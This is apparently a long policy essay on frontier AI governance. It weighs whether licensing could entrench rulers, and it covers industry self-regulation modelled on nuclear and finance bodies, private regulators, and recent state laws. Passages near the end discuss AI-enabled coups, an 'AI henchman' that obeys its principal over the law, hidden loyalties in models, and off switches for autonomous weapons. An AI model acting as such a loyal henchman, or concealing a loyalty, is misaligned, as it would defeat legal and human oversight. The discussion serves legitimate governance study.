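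The best reply builds on Amodei's point that the cost of computing power already limits the frontier to a few companies. A rule with a high spending threshold would therefore exclude few competitors that could otherwise have reached the frontier. Capture may even hinder a ruler, because a regulator that does what the companies want is less useful for disciplining them. This reply supports a high threshold and a short list of tests, but it fails if lawmakers later lower the threshold or if the conditions for a licence make it impossible to publish a downloadable model.

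Governments also tend to keep emergency powers. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs compared the growth of government to a ratchet. A government expands during a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but seldom to its former size, because new agencies acquire defenders and the public gets used to them. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act for the First World War, and President Franklin Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close the country's banks. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force. He expects AI to speed up this growth, because AI-assisted attacks could keep coming, and the monitoring that officials install after one attack would still be running when the next arrives.

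The history shows that emergency powers last, but it is weaker evidence that they keep rulers in office. American presidents have held dozens of these powers and still lost elections and left. Congress also imposed real limits on executive surveillance after the Watergate scandal, as Rozenshtein acknowledges. Expiry dates like those in the FRONTIER Act help keep powers from becoming permanent, though the Secretary could extend an order by making new findings.

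Higgs also coined "regime uncertainty" for businesses' reluctance to invest when they cannot predict the rules. The Daily Economy uses the idea to argue that AI regulation will slow innovation. Such uncertainty also matters for political control, because a company that cannot predict the next rule has good reason to stay friendly with the people who will write it.

### Surveillance as a protection against catastrophe

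The fear that a defence against disaster could become a tool of tyranny predates current AI policy. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the starting point of the modern debate. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons happen to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to obtain. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

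Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing forbidden acts, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

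If someone invented a weapon of mass destruction that was easy to make, ordinary policing would come too late. Bostrom therefore concludes that a general defence against such inventions would need real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere, and that in some cases it would have to be in place before the invention appears. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell describes one version, a necklace with cameras whose recordings AI would monitor. Bostrom also discusses narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored providers make synthetic DNA so that nobody needs a machine at home.

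Bostrom told Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", though critics often read it as a recommendation. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true. A reader's comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* defends him by citing his statement that the reason for surveillance is about as strong as the hypothesis is likely to be true, and adds that he goes on to discuss the downsides.

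Bostrom's surveillance is meant to stop acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, but a government could also use it against its critics. Cameras that can catch someone building a bomb can also catch someone printing a leaflet, and only the people in charge decide which of them the police visit. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* links this surveillance and the licensing of dangerous research to the risk that a later ruler will inherit a system of control that is ready to use.

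In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan had already asked what would make such a ruler hard to remove. He observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's fell to foreign armies within thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China relaxed after Stalin and Mao died. In the highlights he posted on Econlib (2005), he attributes this to the problem of succession. A regime survives its founder only if the next generation of leaders still believes in it. Exposing those future leaders to foreign ideas weakens their belief, but shutting the ideas out makes the regime fall behind freer countries.

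Caplan considers movement towards world government the main political danger, because a world government would have no rivals to fall behind. The main technological danger, in his view, is anything that solves the problem of succession. By that reasoning, AI systems that kept enforcing a founder's wishes after the founder's death would be dangerous even within one country. On Econlib (2008), he repeats his warning that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could easily prepare the way for something worse.

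Caplan's argument applies more to a global authority than to a national regulator, because a country with its own AI licensing agency still has neighbours outside its control. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* accepts that totalitarians could capture institutions built to monitor dangerous technology, but argues that this is not particularly likely because they would face technical obstacles and resistance at home and abroad.

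Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, applied this kind of worry to licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm, so a law requiring that guarantee before release would stop open release altogether. Governments and approved companies would keep the full models while everyone else got restricted products, and this unequal access would make those governments and companies more powerful than everyone else. It would also draw the people who most want power to them. Howard would regulate harmful uses and leave development open.

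Bostrom and Howard disagree most sharply about whether society can recover from the first misuse. If a model helps a thousand fraudsters, police can pursue them and banks can improve their checks, but punishing one person who used a model to release a pandemic does little good. Howard's approach suits fraud much better. His warning about the gap between those with full models and those without still applies to the pandemic case, because a licence might prevent the pandemic and still leave officials with an advantage that no voter approved.

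### Control without a villain

By August 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht thought American AI policy was already moving in this direction. In *Locked Down*, he starts from security risks that he considers real. Models can now carry out serious cyberattacks, and when officials ask about theft or misuse, companies can only give probabilities. Officials therefore seek control, and Leicht thinks they are improvising rather than acting maliciously. The government often reverses part of a measure, but some of it usually remains.

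Leicht describes a process that starts without any law. The administration tells developers that it would like a say in decisions that affect security, and they agree, partly because they fear the consequences of refusing and partly because their own products alarm them. The two sides then come to depend on each other, because the government wants to keep its strategic lead and a rising stock market, and the companies will accept a good deal of control to keep competing.

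Leicht thinks this control could last. Governments failed to keep strong encryption from the public in the 1990s because software is easy to copy, whereas frontier AI needs chips and large data centres that a state can find. A government with the best models could also use them to watch for rival projects and to monitor who makes and uses advanced chips. Leicht still wants officials to address the dangers of AI, but through security measures that spread power among several institutions.

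Leicht's account explains how a government could begin to entrench itself without anyone intending it, but it assumes that the state keeps control of the technology. He says that, unless someone intervenes, the dangerous capabilities of today's frontier models will eventually appear in models that run on consumer hardware. If those capabilities spread before a government builds its controls, the entrenchment he describes might never happen.

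### Exemptions for national security

Governments have also left many of their own most sensitive uses of AI outside the rules. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a contractor. Its stated reasons are that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. The Act does apply when police use a military system for ordinary law enforcement.

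The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation whose 46 members include every EU country, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. States do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence, which the organisation's founding statute also excludes.

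These are ordinary reasons, and neither exclusion permits a coup. National constitutions and human rights treaties still apply to a security service that uses AI. But a company that sells a model to the public must document its risks, while an intelligence agency can use a similar model to map an opposition movement with no duty to the AI regulator, as long as it can describe the purpose as national security. Usually the agency is the first to judge whether the purpose qualifies, and it does so in secret.

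Rozenshtein expects the same difficulty in the United States even if Congress passes new safeguards, because classification could exempt government systems from audits and duties to explain their decisions. He borrows the law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" to describe AI decisions that secrecy hides from outsiders and that nobody fully understands how the AI reached. Courts and legislators would have to overcome both obstacles, perhaps after an automated operation had finished.

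A regulator with strong powers over companies but none over the security services would therefore leave much of the danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups* unaddressed. The regulator might even increase that danger if its rules made advanced models scarce for everyone except the exempt security services.

### How much of the danger comes from regulation

Refusing to regulate companies is a poor defence against a government's own use of AI. If a country repealed all its AI laws, its government could still buy AI, monitor its own staff, flood the public with messages, use old emergency statutes and, as Leicht describes, privately pressure developers. All five of Rozenshtein's mechanisms would remain available, because they rely on powers that presidents already have.

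Disclosure rules would add little to this, because officials could harass a company with extra questions but could not hold back its next model. A duty to report how a model handles political subjects would be riskier, because it invites complaints about the answers. Even then, an official with no power over release would have to complain in public or find another threat.

Compulsory audits and testing involve the kind of privileged access that worries critics of security policy, and they could let officials send a hostile evaluator to a company. Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators at random to guard against lenient ones, which would also make it harder for officials to choose a hostile one.

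Officials can use the more serious forms of leverage only if they have the power to license or recall models. They could then delay a disobedient company, set conditions on how a model answers political questions, or keep a model from the public while the government uses it. Licensing is also the most likely of these powers to reduce the number of developers, because new companies can't earn anything until they are approved. If the government owns the developer, it no longer depends on a private company that might refuse to supply it.

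A licensing agency would also help a ruler more if the ruler needs the companies. It would add little for a government that can do its surveillance with a downloaded model, because no company could stop that government by refusing to supply it. The agency would help much more if the government needed the best models and could get them from only three or four companies.

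## The case for starting governance in industry

Some people want companies to write the first rules for advanced AI, with governments following later or enforcing the companies' rules. They want this partly because a government cannot abuse a licensing power it does not have. Without necessarily believing that companies are more virtuous than officials, they also argue that companies know more, move faster, work across borders and have fewer ways to hurt people who defy them.

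A developer's staff have watched a model fail in training and know which safeguards users have got around. Much of this knowledge never appears in a document that an official could request. Even *From Principles to Rules*, which recommends close public oversight, acknowledges that private companies hold much of the expertise, and proposes that developers work out safety practices while regulators gather information from them. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential inquiry that reported in 2011, thought regulators were unlikely ever to match the oil industry's expertise, partly because they could not match its salaries.

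Companies can also replace an outdated safety test within weeks, without waiting for a legislature. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, says voluntary approaches are easier to adapt than legally binding reporting, though it sees them as one part of a wider set of measures.

A developer can apply one policy everywhere it sells a model, while each parliament's laws have limited reach. In November 2026 seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a common text in Paris. They promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Companies can ignore such a text more easily than a law, although it is also easier to agree on across borders.

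Finally, a company cannot imprison or tax anyone. A customer who dislikes OpenAI's rules can switch to another company's model, while a citizen may have to emigrate to escape the state's. Switching is harder if only three companies sell the best models, or if a person's employer and bank both use the same company's model.

### First, alone, or with the state as enforcer

Three different claims go by the name of industry-led governance.

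The most modest version of the case is that industry should act first. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that self-regulation can build the infrastructure that formal regulation will need, but will probably not be enough by itself. The White House accord of September 2026 leaves room for the same sequence. Six companies agreed that developers should have internal controls, a team to oversee them, an outside assessor and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord adds that turning these steps into law may make sense over time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*.

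Hardly anyone argues that industry should govern AI without any law. The lawyer Marc Friedman (2026) comes close in *Freedom First*. He opposes licences and government approval before release, because he expects large companies to shape the rules and officials to define "harmful content" to suit themselves. But he would still use existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defamation. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the accord's flexibility, but relies on the Federal Trade Commission to punish companies that break their public promises.

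Both rely heavily on penalising harm after it happens. Writing about private auditors in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, Anton Leicht objects that lawsuits may not deter developers who believe their next model will transform the world and make them immensely rich. He argues that only a government has the authority to stop a reckless release in advance. Finance also has a discouraging precedent. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", according to the National Commission.

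Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that industry should write rules that the state enforces. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Every brokerage must join. FINRA can fine a member or expel it from the business, and the member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Minor rule changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

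Thomas proposes that Congress create a supervising agency and require every large developer to join the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in 2023. The Forum would write the rules, and the agency would have the final say. If a model scored above a set threshold on a biological-risk test, its developer would have to run more tests before release, and the Forum could suspend the model if the developer skipped them. Because membership would be compulsory, no company could win customers by ignoring the rules.

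This design reduces the danger of political misuse but does not remove it. A hostile government could still influence the Forum, because the agency would approve the Forum's independent directors and could overrule its decisions. But to target one company, the government would have to use public rules that also bind that company's competitors. Those competitors would have seats on the board and could object, though they might welcome action that hurts a rival.

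OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes its model as FINRA, which the SEC oversees. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), they had first wanted federal oversight, which suggests that they are acting alone more from necessity than principle.

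### How a safety framework works

The rules that developers have tried most widely are their safety frameworks, in which they promise to take certain precautions if a model turns out to have a dangerous capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example.

It begins with a capability threshold. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. The "Critical" level covers more extreme abilities, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

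The company then tests the model. Staff can use automated question sets, ask specialists to probe it, or compare how novices perform with and without its help. They need to test versions that will not refuse requests, since a refusal can hide an ability. A poor score doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability, because better prompting might have raised the score. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution when it released the model in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for them in the company's own framework.

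Under OpenAI's framework, the safeguards a model needs depend on which threshold it reaches. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, which might include filters that block dangerous answers and stronger security against theft. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, because a thief or an employee could misuse it before release.

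Someone must then decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. All three are part of a company that earns money by releasing models. A Lawfare essay on OpenAI's failed experiment with control by a nonprofit board argued that companies should protect their internal overseers from commercial pressure and ordinary management, much as American law has protected independent agencies.

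### From company policy to law

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised governments they would publish their own. Wildeford records in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had done so by the Paris summit in February 2025.

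The EU took up the idea in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework, define levels of risk, explain them to the AI Office, and proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria. Companies may decline to sign, as Meta did. Those that sign can use the code to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act.

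California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty, where previously it risked only bad publicity. But the law does not set the thresholds, so a developer can still write an undemanding framework and obey it.

A statute came two years after the first voluntary policy. Supporters of industry acting first can fairly say that this gave lawmakers a model companies had already tried, though critics can object that the companies chose that model. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes this objection to the White House accord, arguing that if Congress turns it into law, the signatories will already comply, while smaller developers and makers of downloadable models will have to build the required structures from scratch.

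When companies act first, their self-regulation can also become a reason not to legislate. Developers argued for self-regulation when they opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with stronger safety duties, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 based partly on such claims, according to Lawfare. California did move from company rules to law with SB 53 a year later, but only after companies had helped defeat the stronger bill.

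### What nuclear operators built after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power offers the most encouraging precedent. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, President Carter's commission called for strict federal standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) was the first in-depth account of what followed the accident. Rees reports that people in the industry remembered each utility behaving like an "island unto itself" beforehand. Afterwards, the utilities saw that one operator's mistake could end public tolerance for all of them. StoneTurn, a consultancy that reviewed nuclear workers' safety in 2011, notes from Rees's book that they also wanted to escape stricter federal regulation.

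INPO inspects plants by sending in people who do the same job elsewhere. When the National Commission studied it, a team of about 20 fully inspected each plant site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from utilities, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks on site and several more weeks preparing and writing. INPO matched industry salaries, which a public agency could seldom do. Its board consisted of industry executives, but Rees found, according to StoneTurn, that the board rarely overruled the staff.

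INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and showed them everyone's grades. An executive with a plant graded 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. StoneTurn describes the practice as "management by embarrassment". An executive at one utility told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant but knew less about his coal plants.

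Poor grades also cost utilities money. The utilities insure their plants through a mutual company, whose staff may read the grades at INPO's office and charge plants with better grades less. A utility that left INPO would risk losing this insurance. Reddy explains that federal law also ties the operators together, because every licensed operator can owe an additional premium after a major accident at any plant.

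The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs INPO with its power to close a plant. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job, and they were not satisfied with the owner's response. Their concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan to restart, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO had found the problems and supplied the expertise, but the shutdown order came from a public authority.

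American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010, according to Claims Journal. Emergency shutdowns also fell sharply. INPO's contribution is hard to separate from the NRC's, and the National Commission says only that INPO appears to have helped. Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented a near disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002.

This system limits the public's right to know. INPO says that plant staff speak freely only if its assessments stay private, and it fought the campaigner Ralph Nader over the issue for nine years. In the 1980s, a review commissioned by the industry recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the utilities rejected that recommendation while accepting all the others.

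INPO's position has become less secure in 2026. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He also cites the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer federal inspections. But only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others say it is too early to commit, or that they may join later. The government may therefore come to rely on INPO while new companies decide not to join it.

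### How far AI companies meet the same conditions

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* and concluded that voluntary schemes can serve an important function in AI too. Frontier developers meet some of the conditions that helped the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). There are few of them, perhaps a dozen by Thomas's estimate, and they can afford a similar body. INPO's budget was about $99 million in 2010, which is small compared with the cost of frontier AI.

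AI developers share only some of the consequences of each other's failures. One company's accident can lead regulators to question its competitors. After OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, the European Commission sent questions to Anthropic as well. But AI developers compete for the same customers, so one may benefit when another is discredited. Most American utilities in INPO's early years were local monopolies, so they did not lose customers by helping a struggling neighbour.

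Competition also hinders peer inspection. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, but a developer that let a rival's engineers work inside its offices for two weeks would expose its trade secrets. Cooperation also carries a legal risk. The Center for AI Safety reports a lawsuit accusing four developers of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow improvements to them. Under the accord, signatories will meet regularly to set standards, which may give them some protection from antitrust law.

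Frontier AI has no equivalent of the nuclear insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover the major developers against catastrophes. Its author works for an AI underwriting company, but he does not expect the market to produce such an insurer unless lawmakers require developers to buy the right kind of cover.

The largest gap is that the United States has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for AI. In Europe, an industry body could pass a warning to the AI Office, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations did to the NRC over the Peach Bottom plant. An American institute founded now could embarrass a reckless member, but if the member did not care, the institute could do little except expel it.

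### Refusing a government's demands

People who fear their own government have another reason to start with industry. A company's rules can bind its customers, including the government.

Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in a conversation for Persuasion that AI can let surveillance spread without any change in the law. American officials generally need a warrant to tap a citizen's phone, but they can often buy personal data from commercial sellers, and the relevant national-security laws do not count analysing those data as surveillance. AI agents make that analysis cheap enough to use on people of no particular interest to the government.

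A developer can close part of this gap by forbidding mass domestic surveillance in its terms of use, perhaps years before a legislature acts. Anthropic insisted on such a term in a defence contract, which led to an open dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. A written rule adopted before any demand also gives executives a policy to cite and lets employees see when the company makes an exception.

If one company refuses a government's request, the government may just go to a competitor. A rule shared by the leading developers would be harder to get around, which is an argument for adopting such rules through an industry body. Even a shared rule depends on judges who protect contracts and property, so it would do the most good against a government that has started to abuse its power but still obeys the courts.

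The obvious objection is that a company able to refuse an elected government is itself an unaccountable power. Mounk fears a government capable of mass surveillance, but he also considers it dangerous to let private individuals control technology with huge consequences for national security. Executives who refuse to help track protesters could also refuse to help with a lawful tax investigation or a war they dislike. If companies adopted a common rule, the problem would be worse, because a few boards could together deny the government something that voters had chosen and nobody else could supply.

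Defenders reply that refusing to help is different from giving orders. When a company declines a surveillance contract, the government keeps its police, courts and army, and the company gains no authority to arrest anyone. The government can look for another supplier, build its own system or ask the legislature for a law. This is a good answer for an ordinary supplier, but it is much less convincing once ministries need a company's models for their daily work, because the company could then halt that work by withdrawing. Leicht warns in The Dispatch that outsourcing AI governance would also leave officials with less expertise, which would deepen their dependence.

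Companies could make their refusals easier to defend by publishing forbidden uses in advance, applying them to every customer and giving notice before cutting off an essential service. They could also agree to comply with a statute that the legislature has passed openly and the courts have upheld. An official who wanted a forbidden use would then have to ask for it in public. That would hinder a leader who lacks a majority but do little to stop one who already controls the legislature and the courts.

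## The case for dividing authority between states, companies and outside auditors

A company that can refuse a government's demands puts some limit on that government, but the company needs limits too. Supporters of divided authority would split power over AI among governments, companies, courts and outside auditors so that none can act alone. Amodei takes this view in the June essay where he proposes aviation-style testing. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He notes that companies have captured states or come to resemble them before, citing the American Gilded Age and Britain's East India Company.

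Dividing authority over AI is hard to do well. If every body can veto a decision, a dangerous model may stay on the market while they argue. If one party can appoint all the bodies, the division is only formal. The value of a scheme therefore depends on who sets its goals, who tests the models, who can block a model and who can appeal.

### Between a weak state and a despotic one

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson offer a general theory of why liberty needs this kind of balance. They call the state "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's book, and argue that liberty survives only in the corridor between an "absent Leviathan", which is too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights, and a "despotic Leviathan", which is strong enough to suppress the society under it.

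Societies without a state may limit violence through restrictive customs, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the "cage of norms", MIT News explains. A state can free people from these customs, but social groups must then curb the state before it stifles freedom too. Acemoglu and Robinson call this race between state and society the "Red Queen effect", after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. Whenever the state grows to meet a new demand, society's control over it must grow as well, according to the Cato Institute's review of their book.

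In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch people in real time and to replace the judgement of many officials with one centrally controlled system. Or private groups could adopt AI faster than public agencies and use it to manipulate elections or organise insurgencies that the agencies cannot contain. Hammond develops the second possibility in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan*, where he expects slow governments to fragment or retreat to a few core functions.

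Bullock and colleagues also argue that free institutions do not sustain themselves. They cite research suggesting that factory employment strengthened democracy because industrial workers could mount mass protests that were hard for rulers to suppress. If that is right, AI that replaced workers could weaken society's power over the state even if the constitution stayed the same.

For AI governance, the theory implies that denying a power to the state can be as dangerous as granting it, and that a new regulator is safe only if courts, legislatures and independent experts become stronger along with it. But the theory is an interpretation of history and has no scale for locating a country in the corridor, so it cannot be used to decide whether a power to suspend a model for 45 days is too much.

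### Private regulators under public licence

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a market of private regulators for AI companies. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. Private regulators, licensed by the government, choose their own methods for achieving those outcomes. Each AI company must hire a licensed regulator, follow its rules and submit to its tests. Because the regulators compete for customers, they have a reason to find cheaper and better tests than a ministry would. The government checks their results and can revoke the licences of any that fall short.

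A private regulator therefore stands between officials and any particular model. It can refuse to approve the model, and a company cannot lawfully operate without a regulator, so this is indirect licensing. An official who wanted to punish one developer would have to win over its regulator or revoke that regulator's licence, which would disrupt all the regulator's other customers too. To allow appeals, the statute that set up the market would have to let developers challenge their regulators and let regulators challenge the government.

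Competition could also reward leniency, which is hard to detect from results when disasters are rare. Suppose a careful regulator's customers have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless regulator's customers have a 1% chance. After five years, the careless regulator would still have about a 95% chance of a clean record. The government would therefore have to judge regulators by their methods, which requires the expertise it hoped they would provide.

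Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary system. A public body would license private certifiers, which would publish safety standards and audit any developer that opts in. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models, unless the developer behaved recklessly or deceitfully. The certifier could withdraw the developer's certificate, and the government could revoke the certifier's licence.

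Nobody can block a release under Ball's scheme, because a developer without a certificate may go ahead and risk being sued. Officials therefore have little power to abuse, but they also cannot stop a reckless company, and people harmed by misuse lose a possible defendant. As Leicht points out in The Dispatch, developers will seek protection only if liability law is unpredictable enough to worry them. A legislature that clarified the law would make the certificates less attractive.

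### What California and Illinois enacted

California's SB 813 was initially similar to Ball's proposal. Its 2025 draft offered participating developers protection from tort claims, according to The Dispatch. The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 does not include that protection. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

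These organisations would choose their own tests and metrics, subject to the agency's criteria. Developers do not have to hire one, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The law gives nobody the power to block a model. It also creates no special appeal for an auditor that loses its designation, so the auditor would have to rely on whatever procedures the agency adopts and on the ordinary courts.

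Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. A registry governs who may do the testing, but other laws have to set the goals and provide any power to stop a model.

Illinois made audits compulsory when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law's main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, each must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports on whether it has substantially complied with the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's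 emergency management agency and attorney general.

As under California's SB 53, each developer writes the framework it must follow, so the legislature sets the goals only in outline. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, by suing for fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can contest the claim in court before it pays anything. For a company with revenue in the tens of billions, a published report that it broke its own rules may matter more than the fine.

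The closest thing to a licence in Illinois is a disclosure statement identifying the company and its contacts. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the law, forbids a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current statement and paid a fee. This is registration rather than approval, as long as the agency accepts every complete statement and does not start judging the developers' models.

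### Limits on the government's own AI

The California and Illinois laws are checks on companies. The engrossed Illinois text even excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

Amodei would limit the government's own use of AI by law. He would ban fully autonomous weapons within the United States, including in law enforcement, though he accepts that a democracy may need them against a foreign army. Any such weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A court or a legal review panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate oversight. Either method would provide some of the restraint soldiers showed during the 1991 Soviet coup. But the armed forces would have a serious reason to resist an off switch, since an enemy that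 gained control of it could disarm the country.

Amodei would also stop agencies from buying bulk personal data for domestic surveillance, which would put into law what some developers now try to achieve through their terms of use. He proposes that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulator's order, have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use in that action. He suggests adding this right to administrative law, due process or the constitutional right to a lawyer.

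Such a right would help a benefits claimant when the agency on the other side can search ten thousand old decisions overnight. But courts would need a way to establish which system the agency had used, and some government systems may be too dangerous to give to a defendant. Amodei runs a company that could sell the extra access, so lawmakers should ask who would pay for it.

Another approach is to build the limit into the AI. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when the people instructing them want them to. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its principal and ignores the law. Such an agent would be especially dangerous in government.

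If a minister's aide told a law-following AI agent to open tax investigations into everyone who had donated to an opposition party, the agent would check the order against the law, refuse, and record the request. If the order's legality were doubtful, the agent might ask for a legal ruling, and much would depend on who gave it. If the agent deferred to the executive's own lawyers, one compliant lawyer could authorise the investigations. The developer that trained the agent would have a say in what the law means if the agent relied on its own reading. A court could settle the question, but seldom before the agent had to act. Law-following AI also gives no protection once a government has changed the law, because it would carry out a repressive statute like any other.

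Legislatures and courts also need good AI to supervise an executive that has it. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing access to advanced capabilities among several independent bodies. With a leading model, a legislative committee could search millions of agency records for signs of uneven treatment, and a court could examine a claim that a product is dangerous. They would also need staff and procedures to act on what they found. In a case Bullock and colleagues describe, a government fraud-detection system correctly identified sham companies, but the tax department had no clear process for following up.

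Governments can also use several AI suppliers instead of one. If models from three developers review the same decisions, a hidden loyalty in one may show up as disagreement with the others, and no single company could halt the state's work by withdrawing. But if one supplier refuses an unlawful request, a ministry could turn to another, unless the law holds all of them to the same standard.

### Washington and the US states

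A federal country can also divide authority between levels of government. California, New York and Illinois now have similar laws on frontier AI. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the result as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate the same systems across the country. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market.

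This arrangement protects developers and the public from some misuses of power. A president cannot dismiss a state attorney general for pursuing a company the president favors, and a governor with a grudge cannot change the rules in other states. The three attorneys general are elected politicians, though, and one could still single out an unpopular developer. The small fines in these laws limit the harm that would do.

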